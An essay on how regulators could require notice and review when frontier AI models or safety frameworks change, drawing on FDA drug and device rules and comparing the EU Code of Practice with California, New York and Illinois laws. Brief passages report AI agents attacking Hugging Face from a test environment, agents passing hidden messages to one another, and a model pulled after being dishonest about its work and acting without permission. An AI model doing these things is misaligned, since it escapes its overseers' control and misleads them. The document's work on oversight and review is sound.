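| Moderate, in a category that the FDA has cleared for immediate use | An extra quality control that gives more assurance of purity | As soon as the FDA receives the notice |
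| Minor, with minimal potential for harm | Replacement equipment of the same design | At once, with a description in the next annual report |

The company must assess the effects of even a minor manufacturing change before it sells the drug made with that change. It also initially decides which tier the change belongs in, but the FDA can correct that decision. Within the 30 days, the agency can tell the company that the change is major and needs approval, or that information is missing. If the FDA later rejects a change that is already in use, it can order the company to stop selling the drug made with that change.

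The immediate category includes several changes that make a drug safer. A company that learns of a new side effect can usually strengthen the warning on the label without waiting 30 days. A similar rule for AI would let a developer tighten a filter as soon as it found a weakness and tell the regulator the same day. Nuclear screening under 10 CFR 50.59, by contrast, sorts changes only into those that need approval and those that do not.

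Some changes are too large for any of the tiers. A company that replaces a drug's active ingredient has made a different drug and cannot treat it as a change to the old one.

The drug rules depend on good measurements. A chemist can show that two batches have the same purity and strength, and the original approval specifies both. AI developers have no comparable specification for everything a model should and should not be able to do. They could use the tiers most safely for changes with a narrow effect, such as a new filter. Further training would be harder to assign to a tier because it might improve an ability that nobody measured.

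A drug company can also submit a protocol to the FDA in advance, describing the studies it will do for a certain type of change and the results that would count as success. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may allow the company to report later changes of that type in a lower tier. The FDA then reviews the method once instead of at every change.

### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

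The FDA takes this idea further for medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software several times a year, and many of these updates would normally require a new application. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the manufacturer to include a change plan in its application, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

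FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and checking them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition describes these contents in more detail.

For example, a manufacturer might plan to update a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. In the *description of modifications*, it states that it will retrain the program on photographs from additional clinics. The *modification protocol* covers how it will collect the data, retrain the program, test the result and issue the update. The protocol also sets a pass mark in advance, such as finding at least 92% of cancers in photographs that were not used to train the program. In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining might improve the results for one skin tone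 and worsen them for another, so the protocol has to include a separate test for each.

If the retrained program finds 94% of the cancers and passes the other tests, the manufacturer can release it and record the change. If it finds only 90%, the plan does not cover the release. A manufacturer that released it anyway would generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device. The FDA could seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

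A manufacturer will probably need a new application for a significant change that the plan does not describe, or for one made without following the protocol. The same is generally true of a change that affects the device's intended use, such as selling the skin cancer program to diagnose infections. Very small changes do not belong in the plan because they never needed an application. The current guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when they must apply again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

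Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a study of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a way of notifying users. The researchers could not say why so few manufacturers used the plans. Low use leaves little experience to learn from, even for devices with one narrow purpose, though it does not mean that the plans are unsafe.

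A frontier AI developer could use such a plan for changes that it can describe and test in advance. For example, a plan might allow the developer to replace its filters whenever the new version passes a fixed set of tests. A plan for the next flagship model would be much harder to write, because the developer cannot yet describe what the model will be able to do.

### Five changes to an AI model

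Suppose that an AI regulator adopted the drug tiers but asked for a minor-change report every three months instead of every year, since a developer can release several models in a year. Five common changes might fit as follows:

| Change | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| A cheaper model of equal ability | Three-monthly report |
| Access to new tools | Notice 30 days ahead, with a right to object |
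| Further training that raises cyber skill | Approval if the model exceeds the limits in the reviewed plan, otherwise 30 days' notice |
| A safeguard removed for testing | A test plan agreed in advance, with a record of each test |
| A new flagship model | Approval, based on a new model report |

A developer with a cheaper model of equal ability would test it and confirm that it was no better than the reviewed model at anything dangerous. Some designers would want 30 days' notice if the reviewed plan relied on misuse being expensive.

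**Access to new tools.** A chatbot that can suddenly run code and use a web browser may be able to affect other people's computers, even though the model hasn't changed. A notice period would give the regulator time to ask for new tests. Someone designing the rule could reasonably prefer notice on the day of the change, because the developer can switch the tools off again within minutes, but that only helps if the developer notices the harm in time. The type of tool also matters, since a calculator is unlikely to need 30 days' notice.

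**Further training that raises cyber skill.** If the reviewed model completed 40 out of 100 hacking tasks, the plan's safeguards might be designed for models scoring up to 50. If further training raised the score to 45, notice would be enough. If it raised the score to 60, the developer should need approval, because the regulator has never considered whether the safeguards are adequate at that level. Designers would disagree about whether the developer could use the model internally while it waited. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, which is a good reason for the approval requirement to cover internal use. But the same skill helps people find and repair flaws, so a delay also has a downside for security.

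Developers would probably run fewer tests of models without their usual safeguards if every such test needed approval. The regulator could instead approve the test environment, monitoring and stopping conditions, and let the developer run any test within those terms. A more cautious rule would require notice of each test on the most capable models. A less cautious rule would exempt all internal tests because the public has no access to the model, but that is hard to defend after Hugging Face.

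**A new flagship model** is the closest AI equivalent of a new active ingredient. Designers would disagree most about this case, because mandatory approval amounts to licensing each major release. They could avoid that by requiring approval only for models that exceed the reviewed limits and accepting 30 days' notice for the rest, but they would then be relying on tests to rule out dangerous abilities.

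Under these tiers, many releases would not have to wait. At least three of the eight text models that OpenAI released between July and mid-November 2026 were mainly cheaper or faster versions, and they would go into the next report if tests showed no new dangerous ability. Premise 4 is therefore too broad, because a developer can keep its plan current through many kinds of change. The premise is more plausible for flagship models, where a notice can prompt the regulator to do a review but cannot replace it.

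### How notification fails, and some remedies

A developer can avoid a notice by splitting a large change into small ones. For example, a rule might require notice when a model scores at least 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the version before it. OpenAI's 8-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came in five steps averaging 1.6 points. If the steps were equal, the rule would never have required a notice.

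The remedy is to measure from the last version that the regulator reviewed. Let *s*₀ be that version's score, *s*ₖ the score after the *k*th change, and *d* the increase that requires a notice. The faulty rule compares neighbouring versions:

*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₋₁ ≥ *d*

The better rule counts the cumulative change:

*s*ₖ − *s*₀ ≥ *d*

With steps of 1.6 points, the total would reach 6.4 at the fourth step, and OpenAI would have had to send a notice. The starting score should change only when the regulator completes a review. Otherwise a developer could reset the count by sending a notice that nobody had read.

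American medical device law has a similar safeguard. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the FDA, if the older device has changed under a predetermined plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. This prevents a series of planned updates from becoming the new standard for comparison.

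Measuring change from the reviewed version is harder when the changes are of different kinds. A developer might add a tool in March, train the model further in April and open it to more users in May. No single score can combine these changes, so the developer should also list all changes since the last review and assess them together, as French chemical operators do in their review notice. People sometimes split a large change into smaller ones without meaning to, which offshore engineers call "creeping change".

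Developers competing to release a model first have a strong reason to decide that their latest training was not a material change. HSE and the FDA can overrule such decisions, but only if they find out about the change. Developers should therefore report minor changes too, with a short reason for each classification, so that the regulator can check a sample. A list of changes that are always material would mean developers no longer decide the clearest cases themselves.

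The penalty for a false classification also has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose that approval takes 60 days and the regulator's checks catch one false classification in ten. A developer that weighed only the delay against the expected penalty would gain by cheating unless the penalty was worse than 600 days of delay. More frequent checks would allow a smaller penalty.

Many missed notices are probably honest mistakes. In the early years of Britain's rules for chemical sites, the authority saw little sign that operators were reviewing their safety reports in response to changes, and many did not understand the minimum requirements. DNV audits offshore operators, and its *The problem with safety cases* observes that they often overlook minor revisions to a safety case when managing changes to a platform, because the document contains so much information that staff struggle to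 find every part a small modification affects. A shorter plan with an index linking each safeguard to the claims that depend on it would help AI developers avoid the same mistake.

If developers report everything, the regulator may receive more notices than it can read. Ball observes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so requiring a notice for every adjustment would produce about 50 a year from each developer. The FDA had this problem with drug factories. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014) reports that the number of manufacturing notices had been rising for several years. The agency examined the types of change companies were reporting and listed some that they could put in their annual reports instead.

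An AI regulator could do this regularly, moving a type of change to a lower tier after its reviewers had approved many examples without finding a problem. The risk is that an unusual case will be treated as routine. The FDA still expected each company to consider its particular change and circumstances before relying on the list. An AI developer should have to do the same, and should move the change back to the higher tier if its tests gave a surprising result.

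Thresholds on computation cause different problems, but they are attractive because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, long before the model can be tested. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and an American order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used 10^26. These thresholds mainly determine which models a rule covers, but a government could also use computation to decide when a change requires a notice.

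A rule based on a training threshold would miss improvements that need little extra training. Caputo's main example is reasoning, in which a model does more computation while it works on an answer. Better tools and agents working together can also improve results without a new training run. When Caputo wrote, several researchers thought larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, while others disagreed. His objection holds either way, because the threshold would still miss gains made by other means.

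Caputo recommends that regulators also monitor data, advances in algorithms and the computation that models use when answering. For change notification, the most direct remedy is to add triggers for measured capability and wider access. Training computation can still serve as an early warning if developers must schedule new tests after a large training run, but it should not determine the tier by itself. It is also a useful backup when a capability test has become so easy that further improvements no longer trigger a notice.

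## What AI rules require when a model or a plan changes

The European Union's Code of Practice and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all from 2025 or 2026, require a developer to review its framework at least once a year, whereas Seveso III sets a five-year interval. The AI rules also require a report with each new model, however recent the last review was. According to premise 4 of the argument from speed, updates of this kind cannot keep a safety plan current.

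Some of the duties apply when a developer releases or changes a model, and others when it reviews or rewrites its framework.

### The European framework assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, covers models that pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, can use the Code to assess those that rely on it.

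A company that signs must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must then assess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or will do so, or that staff are no longer following it.

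The Code's examples of such grounds include a new way of developing models that could make a risk unacceptable and a safeguard that has become much less effective. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it happens at another company, as long as the models are similar. Similarly, under Seveso III, a fire at one refinery can bring forward reviews at others.

In the assessment, the company judges whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects to develop over the next 12 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about six main models in that time. The company must also list each time it departed from the framework, explain why, and plan how to avoid doing so again. This helps it tell whether the framework is out of date or isn't being followed.

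If the framework needs changes, the company must make them without undue delay. It must add a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and again send the AI Office a copy of the framework within five business days of approval.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

The Code also requires lighter tests at *trigger points* throughout a model's development and use. The company chooses these points and justifies them in its framework. The company can define them by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation the model spends on answers, or the tools the model can use.

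For example, a developer might run an automated test of hacking skill once a month, each time its training compute doubles, and before it connects the model to a new tool. These tests need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. If the hacking score jumped, the developer would have to test more thoroughly or carry out a full risk assessment.

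Trigger points also apply before release, when staff may already be using the model. But the Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, so a developer could choose a few convenient ones and easy tests unless the AI Office challenged its reasons for choosing them.

### The model report and its updates

Under the Code, a developer must do a full risk assessment and write a model report before releasing a model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These requirements reflect premise 3, that a plan gives assurance only about the system it describes.

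The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The public may therefore have the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full report.

After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, new uses, serious incidents and better testing methods. These cover most of the ways a model can change without a release.

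The deadline for updating the report depends on the cause. If researchers discover a weakness, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before customers get the changed version. Article 11 of Seveso III is stricter about notice. A chemical operator must inform the authority before making a change, but the AI developer has five business days after approving the update to send it, and the changed model may already be on sale by then.

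The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model qualifies for the relief described below.

Incidents have separate deadlines. If a model contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

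### Relief for similarly safe models

The Code reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process.

Suppose the reference model completed 40 out of 100 hacking tasks and a cheaper version completes 38. The developer must also check that it foresees no materially different way for the cheaper model to cause harm, and that it knows of no other difference, such as a weaker filter, that would materially increase the risk. If the cheaper model passes these checks for every hazard, the developer must still send the AI Office a model report explaining why the model qualifies, but it does not have to update that report every six months, hire outside testers or publish a summary.

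The Code allows developers to disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. However, a series of small gains could escape full assessment if each model became the reference for the next. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but the Code does not make clear whether a model that used this allowance counts as having done so. The AI Office could resolve this by requiring developers to compare each new model with one that did not use the allowance.

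A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if researchers find it is more dangerous than the developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. At OpenAI's average pace, a developer could release three more main models in that time.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The count includes the original training and all later training of the same model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into small rounds.

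These companies must publish a framework and follow it. They must review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If a company makes a material modification to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out.

Seveso III requires a review of a safety report after an accident or a scientific discovery, but SB 53 does not require this for a framework. Instead, each company must describe in its framework any criteria that would lead it to make an update, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company therefore defines a material change itself, and nobody has to approve the definition. But it must follow what it wrote, which gives it a reason to write something vague.

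SB 53's rule for new models is simpler. A company must publish a transparency report, a short form of model report, by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers. A system card that contains this information is enough.

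Under this law, a company releases a model when it gives the model to someone outside the company, unless it does so mainly for development or testing. A model that only staff use needs no transparency report. For such models, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The summary can only be as informative as those assessments. This reporting duty was meant for models like the three that Anthropic had finished but not released by November 2026.

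California's lawmakers also expected their definitions to go out of date. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department could use these reviews to consider Caputo's objection that computation thresholds miss gains from other sources. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

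SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or block a release. The attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI under other laws.

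### New York, Illinois and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have followed it closely, requiring the same yearly review of the framework, the same 30-day deadline for publishing material modifications and the same report with each new or substantially modified model.

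New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version banned releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

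The final act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. A company needs approval from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to replace the quarterly summaries with another schedule. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office can also write rules, such as one requiring companies to send it their frameworks, so New York could require notice of changes without passing another law.

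Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, or sooner if its information materially changes. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so it has little to do with safety. A company may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without one, which makes the requirement resemble a licence.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin in January 2028.

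The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Such an audit could have caught a problem like the unfinished safeguard at Geismar. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak one.

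Congress had passed no comparable law by July 2026. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed special interests that profit from a lack of regulation, the Daily Herald reported. All three states let developers meet incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard at least roughly as strict, if one appears.

### How the rules compare

None of these rules requires a regulator's consent before a release. Under the Code, the developer decides whether to release a model, and may do so only if it judges the risks acceptable. But Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

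| Rule | Longest interval | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, framework | 12 months | Grounds to think the framework is inadequate or ignored | Updates within 5 business days of approval | AI Office | Commission, under the AI Act |
| EU Code, model report | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New model, or justification materially undermined | By release; updates within 5 business days of approval | AI Office | Commission, under the AI Act |
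| SB 53, framework | 1 year | Material modification | Within 30 days | Public | None |
| SB 53, transparency report | None | New or substantially modified model | By release | Public | None |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | 3 months, or the company's own schedule | None | On the schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53, but the state must agree to another schedule for summaries | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Public and a new state office | None on safety grounds |
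| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53; audit report within 30 days of receipt | Public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | None on safety grounds |

### A year of releases

Northlake, a hypothetical developer, makes a release every two months. It has signed the EU Code and is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply, and every model it releases took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It sends its internal-use summaries to California every three months. It adopts a new framework on 1 January.

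| Date | What happens | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Northlake approves its framework | Copy to the AI Office within 5 business days | Framework on its website |
| 15 January | It releases flagship A | Full assessment and model report | Transparency report |
| 15 March | It releases a cheaper version of A | Model report, with less testing | Transparency report |
| 1 April | Three months have passed | Nothing | Internal-use summary |
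| 15 May | It releases flagship B | Full assessment and model report | Transparency report |
| 1 July | Three months have passed | Nothing | Internal-use summary |
| 15 July | It releases a cheaper version of B | Model report, with less testing | Transparency report |
| 15 September | It gives B more training and a web browser | New assessment and updated report before the change reaches customers | Transparency report, if the change is substantial |
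| 1 October | Three months have passed | Nothing | Internal-use summary |
| 26 October | Tests of flagship C show that the framework is inadequate, and Northlake approves a new one | Framework assessment, then a copy to the AI Office within 5 business days | New framework and reasons by 25 November |
| 15 November | It releases flagship C | Full assessment and model report | Transparency report |
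| 31 December | The year ends | Nothing | Internal-use summary and yearly review of the framework |

Northlake sends the AI Office eight documents in the year: two versions of its framework, five new model reports and one update. Under SB 53 it produces up to 12 documents. Four go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public can read the rest. Many of these documents can share the same text. Northlake also runs the lighter tests at whatever points its framework sets.

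The scheduled reviews hardly affect this timetable. The six-month deadline alone never triggers an update, because Northlake replaces, updates or leaves unchanged each model before that date. The problem with C brings the European framework assessment forward by almost three months. A 12-month assessment may still be due the following January, because the period runs from a release under the Code, with no stated rule that an early assessment restarts it.

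In California, whether Northlake must publish anything about the September change depends largely on its own judgement. The Code lists further training and new tools as reasons to update a model report if they materially change what a model can do. Under SB 53, Northlake instead applies the test in its own framework. If that test considers only training computation, Northlake could give B a web browser without publishing anything.

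Another gap appears in the autumn, when Northlake releases C on 15 November but has until 25 November to publish the framework it rewrote for C. For ten days, the public could be using the model while the company's website still shows a framework that Northlake has found inadequate. Requiring companies to publish a new framework before the first release under it would close this gap and add almost no burden.

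This timetable is evidence against Premise 4. Northlake's documents change as often as its models do, and a conscientious developer could keep them accurate, though the work is heavy. Two months is about 42 business days, so a full set of tests that takes 20 business days would fill nearly half the time between releases. However, neither set of rules requires an official to assess a report by a given date, and whether regulators have the staff to do so is a separate question.

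### Easy to update, easy to loosen

A company that can correct its framework within days can weaken it just as quickly. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 with a promise to pause if the company's safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

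Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company does not stop the others. If they carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, the old promise could have made the world less safe. The company also no longer believed it should keep the promise, and leaving it in the text would have misled anyone who relied on it.

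One argument against the change is that the new condition is likely to apply only rarely. A model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. If leads are usually that short, a promise to pause only with a significant lead may almost never require a pause. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, none of them has to stop first. The title of a 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, is a blunt summary of the critics' conclusion.

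Both arguments have some force, but the change was a loosening in the same sense as OpenAI's 2025 revision. It rested on what competitors might do, and no new evidence had shown that the hazard was smaller. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, which is a reason to want a rule that binds all developers, but that doesn't make its own models safer.

The same revision also made the company easier to check in some ways, by building the policy around regular Risk Reports and public roadmaps for future safeguards. METR reviewed the section on automated research in one of those reports, which gave outsiders a second opinion on a specific claim. Readers would have to judge separately for each part of the policy whether version 3.0 was stricter or looser than the previous version.

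The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and a company may keep a separate framework for legal purposes, as OpenAI does. But suppose Northlake had put a promise to pause in its SB 53 framework. In May, tests show that its next flagship would trigger the pause. On 1 June, Northlake deletes the promise and publishes the new framework with its reasons for the change. It releases the model two weeks later. As long as its statements are not materially misleading, Northlake appears to have complied with SB 53. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but Northlake's framework no longer contains the promise when the model is released.

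The law is less clear if Northlake waits until 1 July to publish. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish but does not specify which version the company must follow in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the old version applies until the new one is public, since otherwise a company could excuse any breach by claiming it had changed its rules the day before.

The European Code makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework. It requires the framework to be at least state of the art, and the AI Office could question a new version that was weaker than common practice. The Code also allows a company to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, with no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office gets the new version only after the company has approved it.

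AI rules could address this problem by treating added safeguards differently from removed ones, as the American drug rules do. An AI developer could add a safeguard at once, but to remove one it would have to publish its reasons and wait, perhaps for 30 days, while the regulator decided whether to object. Longer review intervals would not solve the problem, because they would also delay improvements.

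Some revisions would be hard to classify. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a promise and added reports, and a developer might drop an old test because it flags every model, including harmless ones. The regulator could examine each part of a revision separately and let the developer adopt the stricter parts immediately. Northlake's 1 June deletion of its promise to pause would then have taken effect in July at the earliest, and the promise would still have applied on the planned release date.

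## Reviewing a plan for capabilities that did not exist when it was written

Premise 5 of the argument from speed is that nobody can assess a plan for capabilities that do not yet exist. If that is true, a regulator who approved a frontier AI framework in January would have no assurance about a model the developer trained in June. But the premise treats all new capabilities alike, and a reviewer knows much more about some of them than about others.

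### Four kinds of new capability

Suppose that Northlake, the hypothetical developer with a release every two months, submits its framework to a reviewer in January. Its models could outgrow the framework in four ways during the year:

| Case | Example at Northlake | What the reviewer has in January |
|---|---|---|
| More of a known capability | The best model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks in January and 60 in June | A description of the harm, a working test, and safeguards that Northlake has tried on weaker models |
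| A named capability not yet reached | No model can design a new pathogen, but the framework has a threshold for it | A description of the harm and perhaps a test, but no experience with the safeguards |
| An unforeseen capability | Agents learn to pass hidden messages to one another, which the framework does not mention | None of these |
| A new route to a known capability | A model becomes a good hacker when it can reason for an hour, and Northlake's test allows a minute | A description of the harm and a test that gives the wrong answer |

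A capability is "unforeseen" if the plan does not cover it. Hidden messages between agents are unforeseen if Northlake's framework does not cover them, even if researchers elsewhere have written about them for years.

A new route can be more dangerous than a higher score because the score may not change, so the developer may not realise that its test has stopped working. Caputo's reasoning models are an example.

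### The argument that review is impossible

A supporter of premise 5 could argue for it as follows:

1. To assess a plan for a capability, a reviewer needs to know what harm the capability could do.
2. She needs a test that shows whether a model has it.
3. She needs evidence that the safeguards work against a model that has it.
4. For a capability that does not exist yet, she has none of these.

Therefore she cannot assess the plan.

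The last step before the conclusion holds only for an unforeseen capability. In the other three cases, the reviewer knows what harm to expect. For example, OpenAI described a Critical level of hacking ability in April 2025, more than a year before any of its models reached it. A security expert could have judged then whether the description made sense.

A test can also exist before any model passes it. Northlake could give each new model hacking tasks that only a few human experts can complete. Problems arise when a new route to the capability makes the test results misleading, or when nobody knows what to test for.

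Evidence about safeguards is the hardest to get in advance. A filter that stops a mediocre hacker from misusing a mediocre model may fail when the model is more capable. Northlake could get some evidence by hiring skilled people to play the part of the future model and try to break out of the model's test environment. That would show whether the environment can contain those people, who may be slower than the model or think differently.

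The argument also assumes that assessing a plan means confirming that it will keep every future risk acceptable. Nobody can do that for AI, and probably nobody has done it for a chemical plant. A reviewer might instead ask whether the developer is likely to notice a new capability and stop before it does serious harm. She can answer much of that from the developer's procedures, even without knowing what the capability will be.

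Unforeseen capabilities need a different kind of review, as OpenAI's criteria for tracking capabilities show. OpenAI adds a capability to its main list only if it meets five conditions. There must be a believable way for it to cause severe harm and a test that measures it. The harm must be on the scale the framework covers, impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to repair. An unforeseen capability cannot meet the first two conditions, because nobody has described how it could cause harm or written a test for it. It can join the list only after someone has found it, so a reviewer has to examine how the developer searches for such capabilities.

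### What a reviewer can assess in advance

**The search for new capabilities.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its framework, set up a separate line of work to find and add new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". In the second version, OpenAI lists research categories and promises to update the main list periodically, or when it learns something significant. A reviewer could ask who does this work, whether they read what models did or only the scores, and what they found last year. A reviewer who discovered that Northlake's staff had recorded 12 unexpected behaviours and followed up none of them would learn more from that than from a promise to update the list.

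A developer can also use a general measure of ability to decide when to search harder. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and lists a general capability threshold before its thresholds for particular hazards.

**Conditional commitments** have the form "if the model can do X, then we will do Y". *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about OpenAI's first framework, supports having the developer specify beforehand how security, release and further development will depend on test results. The advantage is that the developer makes the promise before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

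A reviewer can judge such a promise without the model. Suppose Northlake writes that if a model becomes "dangerously good at hacking", it will take "appropriate measures". She can reject this because nobody could tell when the condition was met or what Northlake would then have to do. A better version would require Northlake to disconnect the model from the internet within an hour of it reaching a score of 60, and to keep it disconnected until an outside team had tried and failed to break the new safeguards. It would also have to cover unclear results, for example by treating the score as 60 whenever the test could not show that it was lower.

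**The safety margin between tests.** A developer that tests a model only now and then must act before the model reaches the dangerous level, because the model may improve before the next test. Let *H* be the score at which the current safeguards stop being adequate, *g* the expected gain each time training computation doubles, *n* the number of doublings between tests, and *e* the possible error in a score. The developer should act at a score no higher than:

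*A* = *H* − *n* × *g* − *e*

If Northlake's safeguards are adequate up to a score of 60, each doubling adds 8 points, and the error is 4 points, Northlake should act at 48 if it tests at every doubling, or at 40 if it tests at every second doubling. Its best model had already reached 40 in January.

The early frameworks differed in how often they promised tests. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, praises OpenAI for promising tests at every doubling of computation, while Anthropic promised them only at every fourfold increase. It adds that thorough testing at every doubling would be neither fast nor cheap. In the second version, OpenAI instead promises to choose an "appropriate checkpoint" during training if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. A reviewer could calculate a margin from the old promise, but to do the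 same for the new one she would have to ask OpenAI how it chooses the checkpoint.

The formula assumes that ability grows at a fairly steady rate. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts people who expect continuous progress with people who expect sudden jumps, and explains that this is why they disagree about what is safe. If progress is continuous, experience with one model helps to prepare for the next. A jump of 30 points within one doubling would be too large for either of Northlake's margins. A reviewer can ask Northlake for the largest jump it has seen so far and base the margin on that instead of the average, though the next jump could be larger.

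A stopping rule should specify whether staff who see a result they do not understand carry on until someone proves danger or stop until someone proves safety. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, staff are expected to stop unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so staff do not need to know which new ability made the behaviour possible.

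OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no equally strict rule for puzzling test results. The company's Safety Advisory Group could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. If the automated scores stayed below their preset levels, the group could recommend taking no further action. A model that behaved strangely but had low scores might therefore go ahead.

OpenAI has sometimes stopped a release without a rule requiring it to. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether it was honest with users about what it had done and whether it asked permission before pushing ahead with tasks. Neither problem was one of the three tracked capabilities. The decision is evidence that OpenAI can act on a worrying result outside its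 main list, but a reviewer cannot count on it to do so again without a rule.

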